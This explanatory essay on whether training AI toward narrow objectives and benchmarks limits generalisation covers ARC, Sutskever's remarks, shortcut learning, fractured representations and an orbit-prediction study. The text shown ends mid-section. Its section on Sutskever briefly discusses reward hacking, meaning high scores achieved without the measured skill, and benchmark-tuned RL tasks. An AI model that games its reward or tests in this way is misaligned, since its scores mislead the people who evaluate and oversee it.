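# Narrow objectives and general ability in AI, and the example of scientific discovery

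## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Engineers build most AI systems by optimisation. They choose a quantity they can measure, such as prediction error or a test score, and repeatedly adjust the system to improve it. Some AI researchers have long argued that this produces ability at whatever people chose to measure, but not much ability elsewhere. They contrast these systems with human scientists. A physicist who solves one problem seems to learn a method or an explanation that helps with the next, even when the next one looks quite different. If people can do that, these researchers argue, machines could too, and the current way of training them must lack something.

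### Objectives, benchmarks and two kinds of generalisation

An objective is the quantity that training is designed to raise or lower. An objective is narrow when it is a single measurable target. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks need not be used in training, but people easily confuse them with objectives because developers want good benchmark scores and may choose training objectives that resemble the benchmarks.

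Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Nobody has to decide which skills the text should teach. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the answer to what data to use was "everything" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

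Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The developers give the model a problem, and the model works towards a solution in perhaps thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps. A grader scores the solution, and the training procedure uses that one score to adjust every step. In RL, somebody does have to choose the problems, and they can choose from a wide range.

Generalisation means doing well on cases or tasks that were not in the training data. A model trained on competitive programming, in which contestants race to write short programs that solve set puzzles, may solve a contest puzzle that nobody has posed before. This is a new case of a known task. Working out how best to improve a large, untidy body of working software is a new kind of task, because good judgement matters more than speed and there is no contest score. Researchers call such cases out of distribution, meaning that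 they differ in kind, and not only in detail, from the training data. The argument about narrow objectives is mostly about new kinds of task.

### The four premises

None of the authors below states the whole argument. Assembled from their different versions, it has four premises:

1. AI systems become what their developers optimise them for. Training builds ability at the target and little that the target does not require.
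2. Benchmark targets are narrow. A high score shows ability at one set of tasks, and much less about the broad ability that the benchmark's name suggests.
3. Scientists generalise across problems. They carry methods and explanations from one problem to others that look different.
4. Whatever lets scientists do this is missing from machine learning, and developers could add it.

The diagnosis, in premises 1 and 2, is that a field that trains towards benchmarks will get systems that are good at benchmarks. Premise 3 is a working example of something better, usually Newton, whose single law covered both the planetary orbits that Kepler had described and the fall of objects on Earth. Premise 4 is the remedy, and the vaguest of the four, because people disagree about what is missing. Some look for a new principle of learning, and some for habits such as testing rival hypotheses. Others propose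 open-ended search, which keeps what is new or interesting instead of aiming at a fixed target.

A reader can accept one premise and reject another. Someone could accept the diagnosis but doubt that scientists do much better, or could admire scientists' breadth and expect ordinary training, with enough data, to produce it in machines too.

### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

Many later versions of the argument draw on or dispute François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, an AI researcher, distinguished between skill at a task and efficiency at learning new skills. He defined intelligence as a measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. The foundation ARC Prize still uses his definition.

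The scope is the range of tasks one has in mind, so a system is intelligent only relative to some range. Priors are what the system has built in, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from that practice. If two systems end up equally skilled, the more intelligent one started with fewer priors, practised less, or faced a test further from its practice. Suppose two programs reach the same strength at an unfamiliar board game, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

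A developer with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" levels of skill, as ARC Prize puts it, and this hides how well the system generalises. This is a precise form of premises 1 and 2, that optimising for skill produces skill and that you cannot tell from the score alone what else you have. Chollet's version of premise 3 is about people in general, not scientists in particular. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with something like human breadth, as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. It connects this to premise 4 by treating the ability to acquire skills and abstractions as a precondition for any AI that could speed up innovation.

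Chollet also built a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, describes it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her 2025 NeurIPS conference keynote. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out the part of the picture inside the largest rectangle. The puzzles draw only on what Chollet considered basic human knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, so that extra learning should give nobody an advantage. He wrote 1,000 puzzles and held back 200 of them.

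Scores have climbed fast on ARC and its successors, which Chollet designed so that systems could not do well just through built-in knowledge or heavy practice. Soon after the 2024 contest, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a fresh set of 100 puzzles, at an estimated cost of close to $5,000 a puzzle. The latest series, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the year's contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, four teams passed 85%, and the winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Under Chollet's definition, interpreting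 these scores also requires knowing what each system brought to the test and how much relevant practice it had had.

Mitchell defends premise 2 on different grounds. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the more general ability it is meant to measure. Mitchell holds that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity, because a model's score rarely predicts what the model can do in the world. She recommends the scientific method to the people who test AI, not to the AI itself. Her example is the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who in 1907 explained the apparent arithmetic of a horse named Clever Hans. Pfungst ran some trials in which the questioner did not know the answer and others in which the horse could not see the questioner's face. The horse failed in both, because it had been reading faces to know when to stop tapping its hoof. Accepting Mitchell's argument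 about testing does not commit one to any view on premise 4.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever began with the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests yet fail at things that ought to be easier. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever offered two explanations. One, which he called "more whimsical", was that RL makes models too single-minded. The other was that the teams producing new RL tasks at AI companies take ideas from the tests, perhaps without meaning to, because they want the model to look good on release day. Patel suggested that the researchers were then doing the real reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Sutskever was guessing from what he had heard about these teams, and said only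 that the practice could explain a lot if the models also generalise poorly.

Patel thought developers could respond by widening the training tasks to cover good judgement as well as contest puzzles, or by looking for a way of learning in which practice at one task improves performance at others. Sutskever replied with an analogy about two students. One wants to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and gets to the top. The other finds the subject appealing, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which student would have the better career. Patel picked the second, and Sutskever agreed. He said today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every existing contest problem and on generated variations.

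Patel asked what the second student in the analogy had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some people just have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. When Patel proposed childhood as the human equivalent of pre-training, Sutskever replied that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data that a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes that models make.

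Sutskever thought that evolution might have taken the place of practice in human vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so the fact that people learn them well suggested to him that humans simply have a better learning method.

Sutskever therefore holds premises 1 and 2 about RL but not about pre-training, which he credited with making models better at everything "more or less uniformly". He holds premise 3 in a broad form, since his examples are students and teenagers learning to drive, and he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also holds premise 4, because he takes the human case as proof that a better method exists. His one reservation was that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make the method harder to copy. He said he had opinions about the missing principle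 but could not discuss them in public, so outsiders cannot assess that part of his case.

### The scientist as the yardstick

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University defines AGI as a machine that can adapt at least as broadly as a human scientist, and calls such a machine an artificial scientist. It can set priorities, plan, and perform useful experiments, which requires motives, the ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between exploring to gain knowledge and acting to benefit from it. Machine learning usually treats planning, classification and reinforcement learning as separate fields, but an artificial scientist would have to do all of them.

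For Bennett intelligence is adaptation with limited resources. If system A completes every task that system B completes, and others besides, A is the more adaptable. He thinks Chollet went wrong in treating intelligence as a property of software. Write f₁ for the software, f₂ for the hardware that turns the software into behaviour, and f₃ for the environment, users included, which marks the behaviour as a success (1) or a failure (0). The result is then

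f₃(f₂(f₁)).

Changing f₂ or f₃ can make the same software fail where it had succeeded, so nobody can judge the result from f₁ alone. Bennett thinks Chollet's formal measure has this weakness because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. That length depends on the computer assumed to run the program.

Bennett also criticises current models for needing too many examples, which is a slightly different complaint from the one about narrow targets. A method that needs a great many examples will do badly on anything new, since new things by definition have few examples. He grants that ever larger models may succeed eventually, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He would combine fitting models to data with explicit search through possible solutions, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. He would also have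 learners prefer the least restrictive hypothesis that still meets the requirements. In experiments on binary arithmetic, that preference improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500% over a preference for the simplest hypothesis, though binary arithmetic is very different from laboratory science. Bennett argues directly for premise 4. He builds premise 3 into his definition, without evidence about how working scientists carry ideas across fields, and he has little need of premise 2.

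*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) bases premise 4 on the success of language models. It argues that ChatGPT's kind of intelligence is now cheap and plentiful but still not enough to automate progress. An artificial scientist would also have to come up with novel ideas, conduct research by itself and explain the results to people. The opposing view is DeepMind's old motto about solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else. If the motto is right, scientific ability comes with general ability, and premise 4 adds no further requirement.

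Adding what is missing need not require a new way of training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they consult later. The test games do not change the model's internal settings. Much of this scientific procedure is built into the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices, so we cannot tell from it how much the hypothesis testing contributed.

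### The case for specialisation

Unlike the writers above, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) do not treat narrowness as a fault. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the group, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that humans do not have general ability, that useful AI does not need it, and that the field should aim to build specialized systems.

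Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, yet it is not hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. By any measure not based on human ability, they say, Carlsen is bad at chess, and the rest of us are worse. They argue that evolution fitted people to a range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive the tasks outside that range. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

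The positive case rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarise as the result that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. They restate it in terms of limited energy. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and each task's share falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. Training on several tasks at once can also hurt performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity, which is known as negative transfer. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made its advance with a design and training aimed at that one problem. They argue that protein folding and household tasks such as folding laundry should be handled by different AI systems.

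They do not think this conflicts with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that methods that take advantage of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In their view, future builders of protein models may need to know less about proteins, but will still do better by concentrating on proteins.

Goldfeder and colleagues thus accept something close to premise 1 and regard it as good news. They reject premise 3 as it stands, but grant that people adapt extremely well within their own range. They are closer to the other side on premise 4 than their title suggests. They too think that current language models lack something, and they would judge an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. To increase that speed, they recommend learning from unlabelled data and using world models, which are internal descriptions of how things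 are and how they change that a system can use for planning. They call their own definition most similar to Chollet's, but they reject his use of the word "general" and his wish to measure progress against human intelligence.

Sutskever also partly holds this view. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to keep learning. The superintelligence he imagines resembles a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who could become a programmer or a doctor. He expects companies to turn such learners into specialists, each with a heavy investment in its own field that rivals would not want to repeat. Patel objected that a company with one such learner could put a copy into every job in the economy and pool what the copies learned. Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had a strong intuition that this would not happen.

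## Why would training towards one target produce narrow ability?

The first premise is that training builds ability at the target and little else. This needs an explanation, because a single target doesn't obviously force a system to be narrow. For example, a student who prepares for one exam sometimes learns the whole subject. The explanation has to show why training would settle on a solution that works only for the target when more general solutions also exist.

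### Many solutions fit the same data

Training adjusts a system until its answers fit the examples, and usually many different systems would fit them. Lehman and Stanley (2026) give a simple example in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Suppose the examples are points on the V-shaped graph of y = |x|, with x between −1 and 1. The V fits them perfectly, but so does a triangle wave, which repeats the section of the V between −1 and 1 forever. At x = 2 the V gives 2 and the wave gives 0, and no number of examples between −1 and 1 can show which is right. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

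A learner can give an answer at x = 2 only if it prefers some patterns over others when several fit the data. This preference is called its inductive bias. In a neural network, it comes from how the units are connected, the starting values, the training method and any penalties the developers add.

The "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues used to argue for specialised AI, shows that bias is unavoidable. In the version about learning, if every possible labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, all learners have the same average score on them. For example, if each of three unseen photographs either shows a cow or doesn't, there are 2³ = 8 possible labellings. Whatever a learner predicts for any one photograph, it is right in four of the eight, so every learner averages 1.5 out of 3, the same as guessing by coin toss.

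The theorem gives less support to specialisation than it seems to, and it does not show that ability has to be narrow. It averages over all labellings, and when there are many cases, nearly all labellings have no pattern. The actual world has regularities that turn up in many different tasks, and a bias towards those regularities could help with all of those tasks.

Engineers meet the same problem in practice. D'Amour and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. These models can behave quite differently in use, though engineers often treat them as interchangeable. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges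 for Machine Learning* (2021), behaviour can vary from one training run to the next even after engineers have dealt with known problems such as badly chosen data. The 2020 paper reports examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, predicting patients' risks from health records, and genomics.

### Shortcuts

In those cases the rival solutions do equally well, but sometimes training favours the wrong one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one underlying problem, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when the test conditions get harder. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient on the same research, gives two likely symptoms: face-recognition systems that make many more errors on minority groups, and hiring software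 that favours men.

In an invented example, a system has to learn to tell cows from camels in 1,000 photographs. The background, grass or sand, predicts the right label in 980 of them. The animal's visible shape predicts it in only 950, because some animals are half hidden or facing away. If the system minimises errors and uses only one cue, it will use the background, which gives 20 errors instead of 50.

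Using both cues would not help. If they fail independently, they disagree in about 68 photographs, and the background is right in 49 of those and the shape in 19. The best policy is then to go with the background whenever they disagree, which means ignoring the shape.

If the system is then tested on new photographs in which half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass, the background rule drops to 50%, which is chance, while a rule based on shape would still get about 95%. The learner had made the right choice by the standard its developers set. A real network gets graded evidence rather than two yes-or-no cues, so it would probably use both background and shape, and its accuracy would fall less. Cyber Valley's *Sometimes too convenient* describes a real example, an algorithm that labelled an empty green landscape a "herd of grazing animals" and failed to recognise a cow on a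 beach.

If the developers add enough photographs with unusual backgrounds that the background predicts the correct label only 90% of the time, the same learner will switch to using shape. How narrow shortcuts make a system therefore depends on how varied its training data are. This is one reason to expect more breadth from pre-training on a huge range of text than from RL on a chosen set of tasks. But adding variety removes a shortcut only if the new examples break the coincidence it relies on. A model could predict well over a wide range of cases and still lack the underlying rule. Researchers have tested this possibility with planetary orbits and Newton's law.

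### When the measure becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy.

Suppose a programmer's test score is the sum of general skill and familiarity with contest puzzles, and a month of work can add either one point of skill or three points of familiarity. As long as nobody is trying to raise their score, the high scorers may well be the skilled programmers. But someone who wants a higher score will spend the month on puzzles. Their score will rise by three points while their skill stays the same, making the score a worse guide to skill.

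This pressure can act through the training procedure or through developers' choices. Training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and keeps whatever improves the objective, as in the example of the cows and camels. Developers choose the training tasks, compare designs and decide which version to release. If they go by benchmark scores, they select for benchmark performance even if no benchmark question enters the training data. Sutskever's suspicion about how companies choose RL tasks concerns these choices by developers.

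Different kinds of pressure call for different checks. A new test of the same skill, which the developers have never seen, can show that they had been aiming at the old test. But if the new test contains the same coincidence, as a new set of photographs from the same farms and deserts would, it won't reveal a shortcut. A better training objective won't help much if developers keep using the same leaderboard to choose between objectives.

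Some targets can still work under Goodhart's law. If general skill had been the easier way to gain points, aiming at the score would have improved general skill. Predicting a very large and varied body of text may be closer to that case, because a trick that works on one kind of document helps little with the rest.

Lehman and Stanley apply the law to a network's internal organisation. They argue that if large-scale training does not automatically produce good internal organisation, then optimising narrowly for performance may damage that organisation while scores stay high. Checking this requires looking inside the network.

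### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour, and running it on every pixel produces the image. The image therefore records what the network does on every possible input, which nobody could compile for a language model. Researchers can also draw the output of each neuron, the small computing unit from which networks are made, to see how the picture builds up.

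The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the most appealing ones. The software made random changes to the networks that drew them, sometimes combining several, to produce the next 15. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections over time. Visitors could publish their pictures, and others could continue breeding them. The site set no target. Most images that such networks can draw are meaningless blobs, but the visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

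Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to copy the skull. They first converted the Picbreeder network into a standard layered form that performs the same computation. They then gave the second network the same form but random weights, and trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After 100,000 rounds, its skull was effectively identical to the original.

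The two networks look very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The copy's 12 layers before the output are a patchwork in which the two sides never match, and symmetry appears only in the finished picture.

The researchers also ran weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight, kept the others fixed and redrew the image. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the picture remains a skull. In the copy, every weight they swept produced meaningless distortions.

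A representation is the activity inside a network that encodes something. Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* when the network encodes one concept in several disconnected pieces, as the copy does with the two sides of the skull. They call it *entangled* when things that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a portrait might also change the foliage in the background. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that deep-learning models trained towards a specific objective tend to have both faults. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent things apart.

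A model might have one set of circuits for the arithmetic in calculus problems and another for the arithmetic in physics problems. If it then learned a faster method while working on calculus, its physics would not improve. Separate circuits like these would explain how a system could get a perfect score, with no obvious shortcut, and still be narrow. Kumar and colleagues compare two students who both ace a mathematics Olympiad, one of whom becomes a great mathematician while the other produces nothing new. Sutskever's two students differ in a similar way.

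The copy also looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues looked for organisation across combinations of neurons, which examining neurons one at a time could miss. They redrew the copy's activity along its main directions of variation, and they swept random combinations of weights as well as single ones. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways. Networks built only from ReLU units, a standard type of neuron, were also fractured.

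Even so, the detailed comparison covers only three pictures in a toy domain. The paper does not argue that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training, and it says that SGD may not always lead to fractured representations. It leaves open whether large models have the same problem.

### Search without a fixed target

Kumar and colleagues think the Picbreeder networks are well organised largely because of the order in which their features appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared somewhere between the 20th and 36th steps, followed by a rough face, well before anything looked like a skull. Later pictures inherited the features of earlier ones. SGD trained a network to produce the skull directly, with an objective that did not reward learning symmetry first.

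Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two of the paper's authors, had already argued generally against fixed objectives in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They hold that the steps leading to an important discovery often look nothing like the discovery, so a search that keeps only what resembles its goal discards them. A Picbreeder visitor who is working on an egg and notices a teapot can pursue the teapot instead. Stanley and Lehman see the same pattern in natural evolution and in science and technology, where people often invented the crucial earlier steps for some other purpose. On this view, scientists get their breadth from being free to follow whatever looks interesting, and training towards a fixed target removes that freedom. Picbreeder supports this only by analogy, since breeding pictures is very different from doing science.

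It is also hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the missing target, because the Picbreeder networks had a different search algorithm, a different history of growth and human taste to guide them. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Stanley that used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, but with Picbreeder images as explicit targets and no people making the choices. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This is only weak evidence that the target was the cause, because a large network is not necessarily disorganised.

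Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the parents, rated the results and published one picture after every 20 generations, for 2,000 sessions per run. The researchers compared Gemini's archives with 9,758 pictures that people had published between 2008 and about 2016.

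The models explored less widely than the people, often publishing dozens of slight variations on one form. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a model reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Giving the models 1,000 different personality descriptions raised the variety of subjects to the human level on one measure (0.734 against 0.730), but noisy, uninterpretable patterns then made up 10 to 20% of the archive.

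The researchers also swept the weights of one skull from these experiments, produced in a run with a smaller Gemini model. Unlike the SGD copy, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull. But no weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, so the representation fell between the two that Kumar and colleagues had compared.

Earle and colleagues call this result promising but note the confounds. There is only one skull, it is cruder than the original, and it came from an evolutionary algorithm, which may explain the result whether or not there was a target. The models also had a target, since their instructions included the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." That target is much looser than copying a given skull pixel by pixel.

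### Fixed targets with a better bias

More direct evidence comes from keeping the target fixed and changing something else. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised most of its weights and retrained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. Some of its internal features became symmetric, but the network as a whole stayed less orderly than the original.

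They then took ordinary, densely wired networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its features became clearer and more symmetric. To score the results, they nudged each weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The new method scored above zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while three established trimming methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on all three. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and scores fell quickly with more or fewer. So a fixed target does not lead to fracture by itself, and the network's inductive bias makes a large difference.

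Sheppard, Albalak, Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. They added a second network that compresses the first network's internal activity through a narrow bottleneck and then tries to reconstruct it. The first network receives a penalty when the reconstruction is poor. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. On the butterfly, the best runs had visibly more symmetric inner features than ordinary SGD, but they drew the small body slightly less well. Other runs were less successful, depending on the random starting weights.

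Their second experiment used division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which the numbers 0 to 96 wrap round like the hours on a clock. This gives 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible problems. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on half of them and tested it on the rest. Networks in this setting show an effect called grokking, in which they soon solve the training half but learn to solve the other half only much later.

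The table shows how many training steps the median run needed to reach 99% on the unseen half. Weight decay is a standard penalty on large weights.

| Training | Without the compression penalty | With its fastest version |
|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 98,000 | 8,000 |
| Without weight decay | 1,255,000 | 11,000 |

The penalty did not always work. Without weight decay, two of the eight runs with the fastest version never reached 99% in the time allowed, and only one of eight runs with another version succeeded.

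Grokking is some evidence against a strict reading of the first premise. The developers trained the network only to answer half the problems correctly, and with continued training on that half it eventually learned a general solution. The compression penalty made this happen sooner. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that good representations might require open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues now think that gradient descent could be enough, because the usual objective measures only how well the network fits the data, not how it does so. If they are right, developers could keep their fixed targets and add a preference for regularity. Nobody has yet shown that this works in large language models, and Sheppard and colleagues tested only small networks.

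### What the internal difference changes

A difference between two networks that draw the same skull matters only if it affects something else. Lehman and Stanley looked at catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network could already do. They retrained skull networks on just the region around the mouth, first to open it and then to close it. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder network still drew the rest of the face properly, while the SGD networks' faces had deteriorated.

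The Picbreeder network's unusual wiring could have explained the result of the original skull comparison. To test this, the researchers trained more conventional networks to treat pixels as similar whenever the Picbreeder network did, which reduced forgetting in three of four tasks. For the butterfly, adding a penalty that encouraged left-right symmetry inside the network reduced forgetting by 47%, while encouraging the wrong symmetry, top to bottom, increased it. These results are stronger than the skull comparison because the researchers changed the representation itself and measured the effect.

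The advantage did not extend to every new task. When the task was to paint a large X on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot badly, including Picbreeder's. In a simpler experiment with the V-shaped function, a network that the researchers had hand-built to be symmetric adapted well to a new slope, as long as the slope changed in small steps. It lost its advantage when the new task was an unrelated saw-tooth pattern. A unified representation helps with new tasks that share its regularities, much as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

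### The evidence from language models

The evidence about large models is mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers all three times they asked, but got the total wrong all three times for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that the model had separate procedures for the same sum.

GPT-4 gets both right. It may have learned one general procedure for adding, or separate procedures that now cover more cases. Correct answers fit both possibilities, so the hypothesis is hard to test from a model's outputs alone. Kumar and colleagues count inconsistent answers as evidence of fracture, but don't count consistent answers as evidence against it. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs better measures.

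The evidence on whether language models have good representations is mixed. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have found orderly geometric structures in language models for counting, the days of the week and colours, as one would expect of good representations. But in a 2026 study, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions when a prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

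Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may explain the conflict. Models may form unified representations of subjects the training data cover well, and fractured representations of subjects the data cover thinly. If so, more data would solve the problem for most everyday uses, but would help least at the frontier of research, where little has been written.

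## Can a model predict the planets without finding Newton's law?

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but it did not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained it with his law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as

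F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this yields Kepler's ellipses. It also covers the path of a cannonball, the moon's pull on the tides and the launch of a satellite, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. Kepler and Newton did about equally well at predicting planets, but only Newton's ideas carried over to new problems.

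*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) draws on this history to test whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also found something like Newton's law. Developers train a foundation model on a large body of data and then adapt it to other tasks.

In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The state determines how the bodies will move, and the force is a simple function of the state. A model that has learned to predict orbits by working out the state should therefore need only a few examples to learn to predict forces, and it should apply the same law to every solar system.

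### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. The simulation followed Newton's laws, except that the planets did not pull on one another. Each coordinate axis ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the earth to the sun), and the researchers divided it into 7,000 bins. Each bin became a token, the unit a language model reads and predicts. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

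The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on a new task. They gave it the orbits of the planets in our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the force everywhere else. Its predictions were poor. A very simple method did well with the same 1%, by looking up the two most similar states among those points. The researchers call this method an oracle because, unlike the model, it received the true state. Its success shows that the examples were enough for a learner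 that knew the state.

To see what law the transformer's predictions followed, if any, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies, and got a different formula each time. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

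which does not mention distance at all. Another was the sine of the distance plus 8,569.2 plus 1/m₁. When they ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. I would not take the five formulas too literally, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and a formula search on inaccurate numbers may well return a different odd formula each time. But a model that had learned Newton's law would not have produced such predictions. The researchers also tried an easier version of the problem, training another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses and showing it part of each test orbit. This did not help much. The search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which the force weakens with distance but which is still not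 Newton's law.

### The inductive bias probe

A model could fail on forces for reasons unrelated to the state, so Vafa and colleagues also built the inductive bias probe, a more general test of which patterns a model favours. They fine-tune a model on many small, invented datasets whose answers depend only on the state, then check whether the model's answers to new inputs also depend only on the state.

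Vafa illustrates a simple case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on pad 1 and calls out each move as right, left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on pad 2, while "right, right, stay" ends on pad 3. The state is the pad the frog is on. Suppose researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a model on some labelled sequences and ask it to label others. They do this 100 times, with new random labels and a fresh copy of the model each time.

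The R-IB measure, for respecting state, is based on how often a model gives the same answer for sequences that end on the same pad. In 100 comparisons, a model that tracks the pads would give matching answers every time, and one that guesses at random would do so about 50 times. A model that does so 80 times is three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect, so it scores 0.6.

D-IB, short for distinguishing state, measures whether the model tells different pads apart. Because the labels are random, pads 2 and 3 should get the same answer about 50 times. If they get the same answer 60 times, the score is 0.8, and if they always get the same answer, the score is 0.

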